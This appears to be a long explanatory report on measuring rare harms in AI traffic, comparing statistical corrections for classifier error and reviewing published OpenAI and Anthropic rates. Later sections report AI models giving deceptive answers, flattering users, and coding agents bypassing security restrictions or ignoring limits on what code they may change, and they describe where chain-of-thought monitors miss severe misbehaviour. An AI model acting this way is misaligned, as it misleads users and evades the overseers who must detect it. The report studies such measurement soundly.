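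Researchers now use the same formula for language-model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines it with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4, which compared points from different reviews of scientific papers and labelled each pair as similar or not. People labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 61 of the 70 pairs they labelled similar and 91 of the 94 others. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 has the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

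Ninety-four negative examples may be enough for a common property, but they show only that the specificity is between about 91% and 99%. For a rare harm, a far smaller uncertainty can ruin the estimate. The table shows the effect on the invented service's estimate if the developer assumes a specificity of 99.9% and is wrong by a hundredth of a percentage point. The true number of harmful conversations is 1,000 a day in every row.

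| True specificity | Flags a day | Corrected number of harmful conversations a day | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | 11,899 | 2,112 | 0.021% |
| 99.90% | 10,899 | 1,000 | 0.010% |
| 99.91% | 9,899 | −112 | −0.001% |

The correction subtracts an assumed total of about 10,000 false flags from a total that is only slightly larger, so a 10% error in the number of false flags is as large as the quantity the developer wants to measure. An error in the sensitivity changes the result much less. If the developer assumes a sensitivity of 90% and it is actually 80%, the corrected rate is 0.0089% instead of 0.01%.

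### How precisely must the specificity be known?

To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to twice the true rate, as the table shows. Getting within 20% of the true rate takes about 11.9 million labelled harmless conversations, which is more than a full day's traffic. At a minute per conversation, labelling them would take about a hundred people a year. Reviewing a random sample without the classifier would give the same precision with 960,000 conversations.

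*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for when a grader reduces the number of human labels needed, by comparing the labels needed to measure the grader's error rates with those needed to estimate the rate directly at the same precision. The paper's formula gives the same result for the invented service, which needs about twelve times as many labels with the classifier as without it. With a sensitivity of 90%, the classifier would start to reduce the number of labels only at a specificity above roughly 99.992%, when more than half of its flags would be correct.

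Even for common properties, using a model as a grader rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight language models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to estimate how often each model was right. The graders were often accurate, but only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct review. On a similar test with images, none did. The comparison also favours the graders because it leaves out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to test them on. On the invented service, a random search finds one harmful conversation in 10,000. The developer can't shorten the search by taking harmful examples from the flagged conversations, because the classifier has already caught all of those and its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

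*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting a corrected rate. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error and is a good reason to distrust the result. But a high J does not show that the corrected rate is reliable when the harm is much rarer than the false flags. The invented classifier has this problem even though its J is 0.899, far higher than any that Fiedler measured in tests of two graders on maths and biology questions.

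Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. On the invented service, it is more than nine-tenths. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the failure rate and grader error rates that best explain a small human-labelled set and a large grader-labelled one, while keeping the rates within fixed limits. For the invented service, those limits would have to be very tight. Even if the classifier were known to flag between 0.05% and 0.15% of harmless conversations, the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.066%.

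### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations

Instead of measuring the classifier's error rates, the developer can check its decisions directly. This is a form of stratified sampling, with the flagged and unflagged conversations as the two groups:

1. Count the flags. The classifier flags 10,899 conversations a day and leaves 9,989,101 unflagged.
2. Review a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 165 out of 2,000 are harmful, the precision is 8.25%, and the flagged group contains about 899 harmful conversations a day.
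3. Review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the group contains about 100 a day.
4. Add the two estimates, which gives 999.

The developer does not need to know the classifier's specificity, because if the classifier starts flagging more harmless conversations, reviewers will find that a smaller share of the flagged ones are harmful, and the estimate will adjust. Reducing the error to 20% takes about 115,000 reviews if they are divided optimally between the two groups, with 10,000 for flagged conversations and 105,000 for unflagged ones.

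As with any stratified sample, the developer can't skip the low-risk group, and the interval has to allow for harm in that group that the sample missed by chance.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines automated labels on all the traffic with human labels on a small random sample. The developer uses the human labels to estimate the average error in the automated labels, then subtracts that error from the apparent rate for all traffic. Suppose reviewers label one million conversations from the invented service and find 100 harmful, including any that the classifier missed. The classifier flags 1,090 of the same conversations, so it overstates the rate in the sample by 0.099 percentage points. Subtracting this from the apparent rate of 0.109% for all traffic gives a corrected rate of 0.01%.

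The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that this holds because the labelled sample was drawn at random, and that it requires no assumption about how the classifier errs. The developer therefore can't replace that sample with a convenient set of old test cases.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise. In a sample of one million, the number of false flags would typically vary by about 32 between samples, while the number of harmful conversations would vary by about 10. Subtracting the classifier's error adds more noise than using its labels removes. Under the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the variance is about ten times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, so the method would need about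 ten times as many labels to be as precise.

A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the automated labels less weight. It multiplies each label by a factor λ, both in the full traffic and in the labelled sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen λ keeps its variance no higher than with human labels alone. On the invented service the best λ is about 0.083, so each flag counts as about a twelfth of a harmful conversation, but this cuts the number of human labels needed by only about 7%. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) similarly reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions carry no information.

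The table compares how many human labels each method needs to get within 20% of the true rate when labelling is spread over many days and the classifier runs on all traffic.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 11.9 million |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 9.7 million |
| Random sample, no classifier | 960,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 889,000 |
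| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | 115,000 |

When a harm is rare, a classifier is most useful for choosing which conversations people should review. Tuned prediction-powered inference with a random sample extracts nearly all the information it can from the classifier's flags, but reviewers still spend most of their time on conversations that add very little to the estimate.

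The differences are smaller when the property is common. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, where each model won about half the time, and gave each method human labels for a tenth of the data. The graders' uncorrected rates were unreliable, and in several comparisons their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100.

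More elaborate methods choose which items people should label as the work proceeds. They can be efficient, but *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found that on one dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. Stratified samples have the same problem.

### Carrying a calibration to another period

Human labels are expensive, so a developer would like to collect them once and use them for months. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) sets out what must stay the same for this to work. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base period, and researchers estimate the share of items at each classifier score that are truly positive. Together with the number of items at each score, these shares describe the full relationship between scores and true labels in that period. In the extrapolation phase, they run the same classifier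 on items from a later period without collecting new labels, and assume that some part of the relationship has not changed.

One possible assumption is that a conversation with a given score is as likely to be harmful as it was before. If 8% of flagged conversations were harmful in the base period, then 8% of those flagged now are harmful. Wu and Resnick call this a stable calibration curve. Pinterest relies on it when it reuses its daily labels to estimate rates for other sets of views. The alternative, known as stable class-conditional densities, is to assume that the classifier's scores are distributed as before within each class, harmful and harmless. Its sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, which the Rogan-Gladen correction requires.

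Suppose that flags on the invented service rise by 9%, from 10,899 to 11,899 a day. If precision is constant, harmful conversations have risen by 8%, from 1,000 to about 1,083. If sensitivity and specificity are constant instead, harmful conversations have more than doubled, to about 2,112. If flags fell to 9,899, the first assumption would give an estimate of 917 and the second would give a negative number.

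The correct estimate depends on why the number of flags changed. If more people with harmful aims arrive and write as earlier ones did, the classifier's error rates stay the same and harm has doubled. If a poisoning is in the news and the classifier mistakenly flags a thousand people's harmless questions about it, there are still 1,000 harmful conversations. Neither the error rates nor the precision stays constant in that case, but assuming constant precision gives a much closer estimate.

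Wu and Resnick relate the choice to cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms, so a test's error rates may carry over from one population to another even when the disease becomes more common. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which makes a stable calibration curve more plausible. The curve can still shift, because very different comments can get the same score and the mix of them can change. Harmful use seems closer to the disease, since the user's aim usually comes before the prompt, while harmful output seems closer to toxicity, since reviewers judge it from the text. In real traffic both kinds of change probably happen at once.

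In Wu and Resnick's simulations, a wrong assumption about what stayed stable distorted prevalence estimates most when the classifier was weak. Assuming constant error rates when the calibration curve was actually stable produced an estimate of 98% for a true prevalence of 33%. The opposite mistake produced an estimate of 24% for a true prevalence of 60%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption moved the estimates by no more than about 7 percentage points. These simulated rates were far higher than 0.01%, a rate at which the two assumptions lead to very different estimates even if the classifier has a specificity of 99.9%.

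Wu and Resnick also applied the framework to comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowd workers labelled about 3,500 comments from August 2021. Wu and Resnick used these labels and scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, to estimate toxicity in every week of 2022. The choice of assumption changed the estimates by much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter looked more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, but less toxic if the error rates were assumed to be constant.

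In May 2022 the classifier changed, and many comments began to get much lower scores. The uncorrected series fell sharply, although there was no reason to think people had become more polite. Wu and Resnick scored their labelled comments with both versions and estimated a separate calibration curve for each. The estimates corrected with these curves stayed roughly level across the change. A developer that keeps its labelled conversations can do the same whenever it updates a classifier.

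Wu and Resnick suggest checking whether an old calibration still holds by labelling a second sample from a later period and comparing it with the original. Another check is to repeat the estimates with an independent classifier, since similar results make an assumption more believable. Calibrations for misuse need frequent checks because people adapt. If they switch to phrasings that the classifier misses, estimates from an old calibration will be too low under either assumption.

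### Comparing two models with one calibration

Reusing a calibration is also risky when a developer compares a new model's safety with the old one's. Suppose both models have the same true rate of 0.01%, but the new one adds more safety warnings to its harmless answers, so the classifier wrongly flags 0.11% of its harmless answers instead of 0.10%. With the old model's calibration, the new model would appear twice as harmful.

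Fiedler found errors of this kind in graders' assessments of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, a Mistral grader had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one model's calibration for both can reverse the comparison, and in Fiedler's study it produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a poor grader and a large difference in J between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Labelling a separate sample of each model's responses fixes this, but loses much of the saving from a shared calibration.

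### A large correction in police records

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives a measured example of how much a correction can change a rate. Relins and Birks wanted to know how often the police deal with people affected by mental illness, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. A UK force gave them 2,977 incident logs, which they divided into 3,850 segments. A small Llama model they had trained for the task classified every segment five times for each problem, because its answers often changed from one run to the next.

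The model labelled 12.8% of incidents as containing some evidence of substance misuse. After correction, the figure was 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The figure for homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model had treated single instances of drug use as long-term abuse, confused alcohol with illegal drugs, and counted hotel stays as signs of homelessness.

A reviewer checked 250 segments, chosen to include many where the model had found strong or uncertain evidence. For each of the model's labels, Relins and Birks calculated how often the reviewer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it or rejected it. They then relabelled all 3,850 segments at random according to those frequencies and counted the incidents that still showed evidence. To obtain the interval, they repeated this 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample from the 250 reviewed segments.

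The interval is probably too narrow. The reviewer found no missed substance misuse in the 166 segments the model had marked as having no evidence, so none of the 10,000 repetitions could add any missed cases. By the rule of three, the model could still have missed substance misuse in up to 1.8% of such segments. If the 166 were typical, these misses could add about 1.6 percentage points to the 5.0%.

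A single reviewer made all the corrections, and nobody measured whether a second would have agreed. Relins and Birks argue that any competent reviewer would have rejected the hotel stays, and that the errors ran so strongly in one direction that the overall pattern would hold with a different reviewer. They seem right about the direction of the correction, but its exact size is less certain, because the reviewer weakened 13 of the 34 strong labels for substance misuse without rejecting them, which is a matter of judgement. The reviewer also saw the model's label when assessing each segment, which may have influenced the decision.

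The force's own records were not a better reference. Control-room staff had marked only 34 incidents as involving substance misuse, and the model found no evidence of it in the text of 11 of those. Relins and Birks read some of the logs where the marks and the model disagreed. Staff had marked prank calls and traffic incidents but not logs that plainly described drug use, so Relins and Birks decided not to treat the marks as correct.

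### When the reference labels are wrong

Every method above treats some set of human labels as correct. For rare harms, even very good reviewers can distort the rate. In a random sample of 960,000 conversations from the invented service, 96 are harmful. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, they add another 96 and double the estimate. Mistakes in a stratified sample can distort the rate just as much, because each unflagged conversation that reviewers mark as harmful represents about 95 conversations in the traffic.

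Dobi and colleagues compared single reviewers with the majority vote of three, using items that policy experts had labelled. In one policy area, the majority vote wrongly flagged 1.9 percentage points fewer of the harmless items than single reviewers did, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of them. Such test sets probably contain more borderline items than ordinary traffic does, but even an error rate 200 times lower would double the estimate for the invented service. Specialists also disagree with each other, as clinicians did when they graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI.

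A developer can easily check for false positives by having a panel of experts recheck all of the roughly 190 conversations that reviewers marked as harmful. Finding the harm that reviewers missed is much harder, because it could be anywhere in the other 960,000 or so.

Reviewers' labels also depend on how much context they see. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used a set of replies to news comments that two groups of crowd workers had labelled. Workers who saw each reply alone labelled 7.2% of the replies toxic, while those who also saw the comment it answered labelled 1.2% toxic. Two developers with the same written rules could similarly get very different rates if one's reviewers read single messages and the other's read whole conversations.

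When several language models replace human graders, a majority vote among them removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that most of them share. Yue and Vance found that all seven language models they tested too often labelled comments toxic when they contained the word "you". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

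The bias created a false trend. Replies deep in a discussion contain the word "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates raised the false trend to 2.02 points per level, because the correction assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, and Haiku's errors were concentrated in the deeper replies. Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem. Among the seven models, the two that agreed best with people exaggerated the trend most.

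Haiku did not show this bias in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, so the bias may not affect measurements of AI traffic. Other biases could have the same effect. For example, if a grader is more likely to flag text that contains medical vocabulary, a service will appear to become more dangerous as more doctors use it. The best protection is to have people label a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known. In Yue and Vance's simulations, about a thousand labels on well-chosen items were enough to rule out Haiku's trend.

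Changing the grader or the rules can also make earlier and later measurements hard to compare. In one policy area at Pinterest, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violating items than a single human reviewer did, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. Switching between these models could look like a real change in the amount of violating content. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep the same model version where they can, record which version of the policy and prompt produced each label, and periodically relabel older samples under the current rules.

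Relabelling an earlier sample under new rules lets a developer separate a change in the rules from a change in behaviour. Suppose the measured rate on the invented service rises from 0.010% to 0.018% in the month the developer broadens its definition of fraud. If the previous month's sample gives 0.015% under the new definition, most of the rise comes from the definition, and the increase under a single definition is from 0.015% to 0.018%. The developer can only make this comparison if it still has the previous month's conversations.

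## What rates of harm have developers found in their own traffic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from their own traffic, usually without the human labels or error rates needed for the corrections above. Most of these rates cover user distress or bad behaviour by the models, and few cover misuse.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for messages was 0.05%, using a wider definition that included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared among 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages.

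These rates describe the users, so they would be the same however well ChatGPT had responded. They indicate how many people a bad response could hurt, which is useful for deciding where to put safeguards.

The two suicide figures are not directly comparable, because only the message figure includes hints of suicidal thoughts. Under that wider definition, the share of users would probably be above 0.15%. Adding the three user figures would overstate the total, because some people show signs of more than one problem.

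Detection is the weakest step. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly affect the numbers, and that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it announced the rates without a sample size, a confidence interval, or values for precision and recall, so readers can't correct the rates for detection errors.

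Wrongly flagging just one message in 10,000 would produce the entire 0.01% message rate for psychosis and mania, and the user rate could be even more sensitive to false flags. Suppose each user sends 100 messages a week, the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count a user. The false flags would add only 0.001 percentage points to the message rate, but they would wrongly count about 0.1% of users each week, more than the 0.07% reported. OpenAI may well guard against this, for example by checking the whole conversation before counting someone, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

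The announcement includes one measure of reliability. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Because they were grading responses, their agreement doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified the 0.07% of users.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced inadequate responses in production traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave only relative reductions, so a 65% reduction could mean that the rate fell from 50% to 17.5% or from 2% to 0.7%. The clinicians found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%, but they compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. Their results support OpenAI's claim that the model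 improved, though they can't confirm by how much in ordinary traffic.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's most detailed published measurement is about a subtler kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do.

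The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 and analysed them with Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

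The scale for reality distortion shows how much the result depends on where the line falls. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild. Validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for each level:

| Distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality (false beliefs) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
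| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, had severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues calculate that the same rate would mean 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's description of its chart gives a figure nearer 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude.ai conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many people use the site for coding. If half of those conversations moved to a separate coding tool, the overall rate would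 rise by about a quarter with no change in the remaining conversations.

### How far to trust the intervals

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actualised disempowerment, their term for harm that had actually happened. One form is actualised reality distortion, in which the user appears to have adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting an alleged conspirator. They found this in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%.

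The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and it covers only sampling error. To test the screening step, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 other conversations. The screen had removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it removes actualised cases equally often, the estimate should be

0.048% / (1 − 0.117) ≈ 0.054%

which is above the top of the published interval. The interval itself would move to about 0.051% to 0.059%. Any miss rate above roughly 8% would be enough to push the estimate out of its own interval.

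The true miss rate could be higher or lower than 11.7%. The 5,000 test conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the screen kept 21.6% of them, compared with 7.35% of the main sample. The screen may do worse on the main sample because its mix of conversations is different. But the screen missed fewer cases at the higher severity levels, and actualised cases may be among the most obvious, so the rate could also be lower.

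False positives would instead make the estimate too high. Opus checked for actualised harm only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. For reality distortion, there were about 7,200 of these, and it found signs of actual harm in about 720. If it wrongly found such signs in one in twenty of the 7,200, half of the 720 cases would be false. Sharma and colleagues refined this part of the grader on a handful of real examples, and argue that a grader prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they searched for those examples. That rules out a very high error rate, but probably not a rate of 5% among conversations that already look worrying.

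The 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential has a similar weakness. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is respectable for such a subjective task, but it isn't enough to verify a rare category. Wrongly rating about 1% of the conversations that passed the screen as severe would be enough to produce all 1,140 severe cases. Even if Opus made no such error on the 50 test conversations, the rule of three would allow an error rate of up to 6%.

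Errors of a single level can also inflate the severe rate substantially, because moderate cases of reality distortion are about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the conversations it rated severe. Although the intervals are narrow, Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture and not a precise estimate.

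They think their count of actualised harm is probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is plausible, and the grader also assessed each conversation separately, so it could not connect advice in one conversation with regret expressed in a later one. But nobody has measured whether these missed cases outnumber the false positives.

The study doesn't measure misuse. Its screen removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues argue that a model should not empower someone to pursue a harmful aim. If a man asks Claude to script messages that will frighten his former partner, his conversation is left out of the numerator but still counts toward the 1.5 million in the denominator.

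Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. This trend rests on weaker data. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Changes in the topics people discussed don't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But as models improve, fewer people may click the button to complain about simple mistakes, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

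### Deceptive answers

OpenAI has published several rates of deception in its system cards, the safety testing reports it releases with new models. It defines a deceptive answer as one that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, such as by claiming to have run a test it never ran. OpenAI looks for such answers with a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

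OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a deception monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor's precision was 81% and its recall was 84%.

If the monitor's precision and recall were the same in real traffic, its errors would nearly cancel. Multiplying the apparent rate by the precision and dividing by the recall would give a true rate of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking. But precision depends on how common deception is in the test dataset, and OpenAI doesn't give that share. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 test conversations were deceptive. The monitor would catch 84 of them, and a precision of 81% would mean about 20 false flags among the other 900, a false-flag rate of 2.2%. At that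 rate in real traffic, false flags could account for every flag on GPT-5 Thinking. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then give about 3.2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5 Thinking.

Deception probably didn't disappear, since the monitor may make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations than on test cases chosen to be informative. The calculation still shows that the published precision and recall are compatible with very different true rates. Labelling a random sample of the flags from real traffic would narrow the range a lot.

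OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) put the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6%. OpenAI got this figure by running the monitors on large samples of traffic from A/B tests, in which it gives some users a new model before general release. It describes the rate as slightly lower than GPT-5's and significantly lower than GPT-5.1's.

A fall in the deception rate from 2.1% to 1.6% could mean that the model was more honest or that the monitor missed more deception. OpenAI later tested how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning (its "monitorability"), and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking. The decline came mainly from two groups of tests, and problems with the tests may explain part of it, so it may not have affected the deception rate. But the problem could grow. OpenAI again reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra,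 released in September 2026, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's reasoning is visible, a deception rate based on that reasoning can fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

The rate also combines faults of very different seriousness. OpenAI's categories include lying about what a tool returned, inventing citations, and sounding more confident in the answer than in the reasoning. In one category, GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 because it omitted citations that its instructions required, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite. A missing citation counts as much as an invented test result, though a user would care far more about the invented result.

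Privacy measures can also create false positives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests on representative ChatGPT prompts, which suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that some of the increase came from its process for removing identifying details from conversations. If the process deletes a name or date that the user supplied, a correct answer that repeats it could look fabricated.

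OpenAI reported only relative changes for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI rightly based these estimates on a random sample of responses, but without GPT-4o's rate, readers can't work out how often the new model is sycophantic.

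### Misaligned actions by coding agents

Coding agents are models that carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. They can do damage without anyone asking them to, for example by deleting work or bypassing a security restriction. OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which is for serious problems such as coherent scheming.

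A total of 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions is a rate of about 0.001% to 0.01%. Many of the alerts came from employees who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in normal work was lower. No alert reached the highest level, which is strong evidence against common forms of scheming. By the rule of three, having no such alerts in even 10 million sessions would put the rate below 3 in 10 million, provided the monitor catches every case. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every incident that employees separately reported, but employees may not have noticed every incident.

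To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent internal coding sessions, had the model redo the last turn with simulated tools, and graded each result's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, the same rate as for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and level 4 never occurred. GPT-5.5 had slightly more low-severity cases. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

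OpenAI published unusually detailed tests of the monitor's recall. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as level 3, the monitor assigned level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It classified each transcript ten times, but the sample is still only 21 transcripts, and a monitor that misses about 13% of such cases could catch all 21 by luck. On 63 borderline transcripts, recall was 69%. These figures could also be too high if OpenAI found the transcripts through its own monitoring, because cases the monitor misses would rarely enter the test set.

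More worryingly, the monitor often underrates severe misbehaviour of kinds that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this by removing one category at a time from the instructions and rerunning the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss most examples of a new kind of severe misbehaviour, which would then also be missing from the published rate of 0.01%. OpenAI says it is developing further checks to send unusual low-scoring cases for review.

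High recall also doesn't show that the 0.01% rate is real, because false flags alone could produce a rate this low. The sessions belong to OpenAI's employees, who may use agents quite differently from its customers, and OpenAI treats the results as a guide to the risks of internal use. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended monitoring to all external traffic in which the model uses tools. This could eventually provide a rate for customers.

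### Blocks, benchmarks and forecasts

System cards also report how much activity safeguards block, which is different from the rate of harm in traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI deliberately made these safeguards more conservative, so the increase doesn't show that attempted misuse has grown tenfold. Because the safeguards can also interrupt harmless work, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

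Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a day, of which 500 are harmful. The developer then lowers the threshold, and the filter blocks 10,000 a day, of which 800 are harmful. Blocks have risen tenfold, but harmful requests caught have risen by only 60%, and false alarms have gone from 500 to 9,200. As with any flags, estimating misuse from blocks requires reviewing samples of both blocked and unblocked requests.

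Error rates on OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" can also be mistaken for rates of harm in average traffic. The benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble difficult examples from real traffic, and OpenAI built them around cases that its models were handling badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 failed the harassment benchmark 17.8% of the time. On representative traffic, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would break the harassment policy, which is more than 300 times lower.

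Hard tests can also exaggerate an improvement. When OpenAI removed images from prompts and asked about them anyway, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%, a nearly tenfold difference. In representative traffic, the monitor flagged o3 only 2.3 times as often as GPT-5 Thinking. Only the traffic figures reflect how often people encounter the problem.

Even forecasts from the same company can be impossible to compare. In July 2026 OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 0.0086% for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. It had changed its forecasting process in between, and it warns that the April estimates are not comparable with its newer measurements. When it ran both models through the new process, it found about the same average rate of disallowed content and no significant change in harassment, so the difference between the two system cards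 probably doesn't reflect a real improvement.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table brings the published rates together. It includes the rate of unsafe help with self-harm that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT traffic.

| Source and traffic | Property | Rate | Labelling method | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages | Automated detection | Unknown false-flag rate |
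| Same | Suicidal planning or intent (users); any suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.05% of messages | Automated detection | Different definitions for users and messages |
| Same | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages | Automated detection | Unclear line between healthy and unhealthy use |
| Sharma and colleagues, 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | Haiku 4.5 screen, then Opus 4.5 | Only 50 human-labelled conversations |
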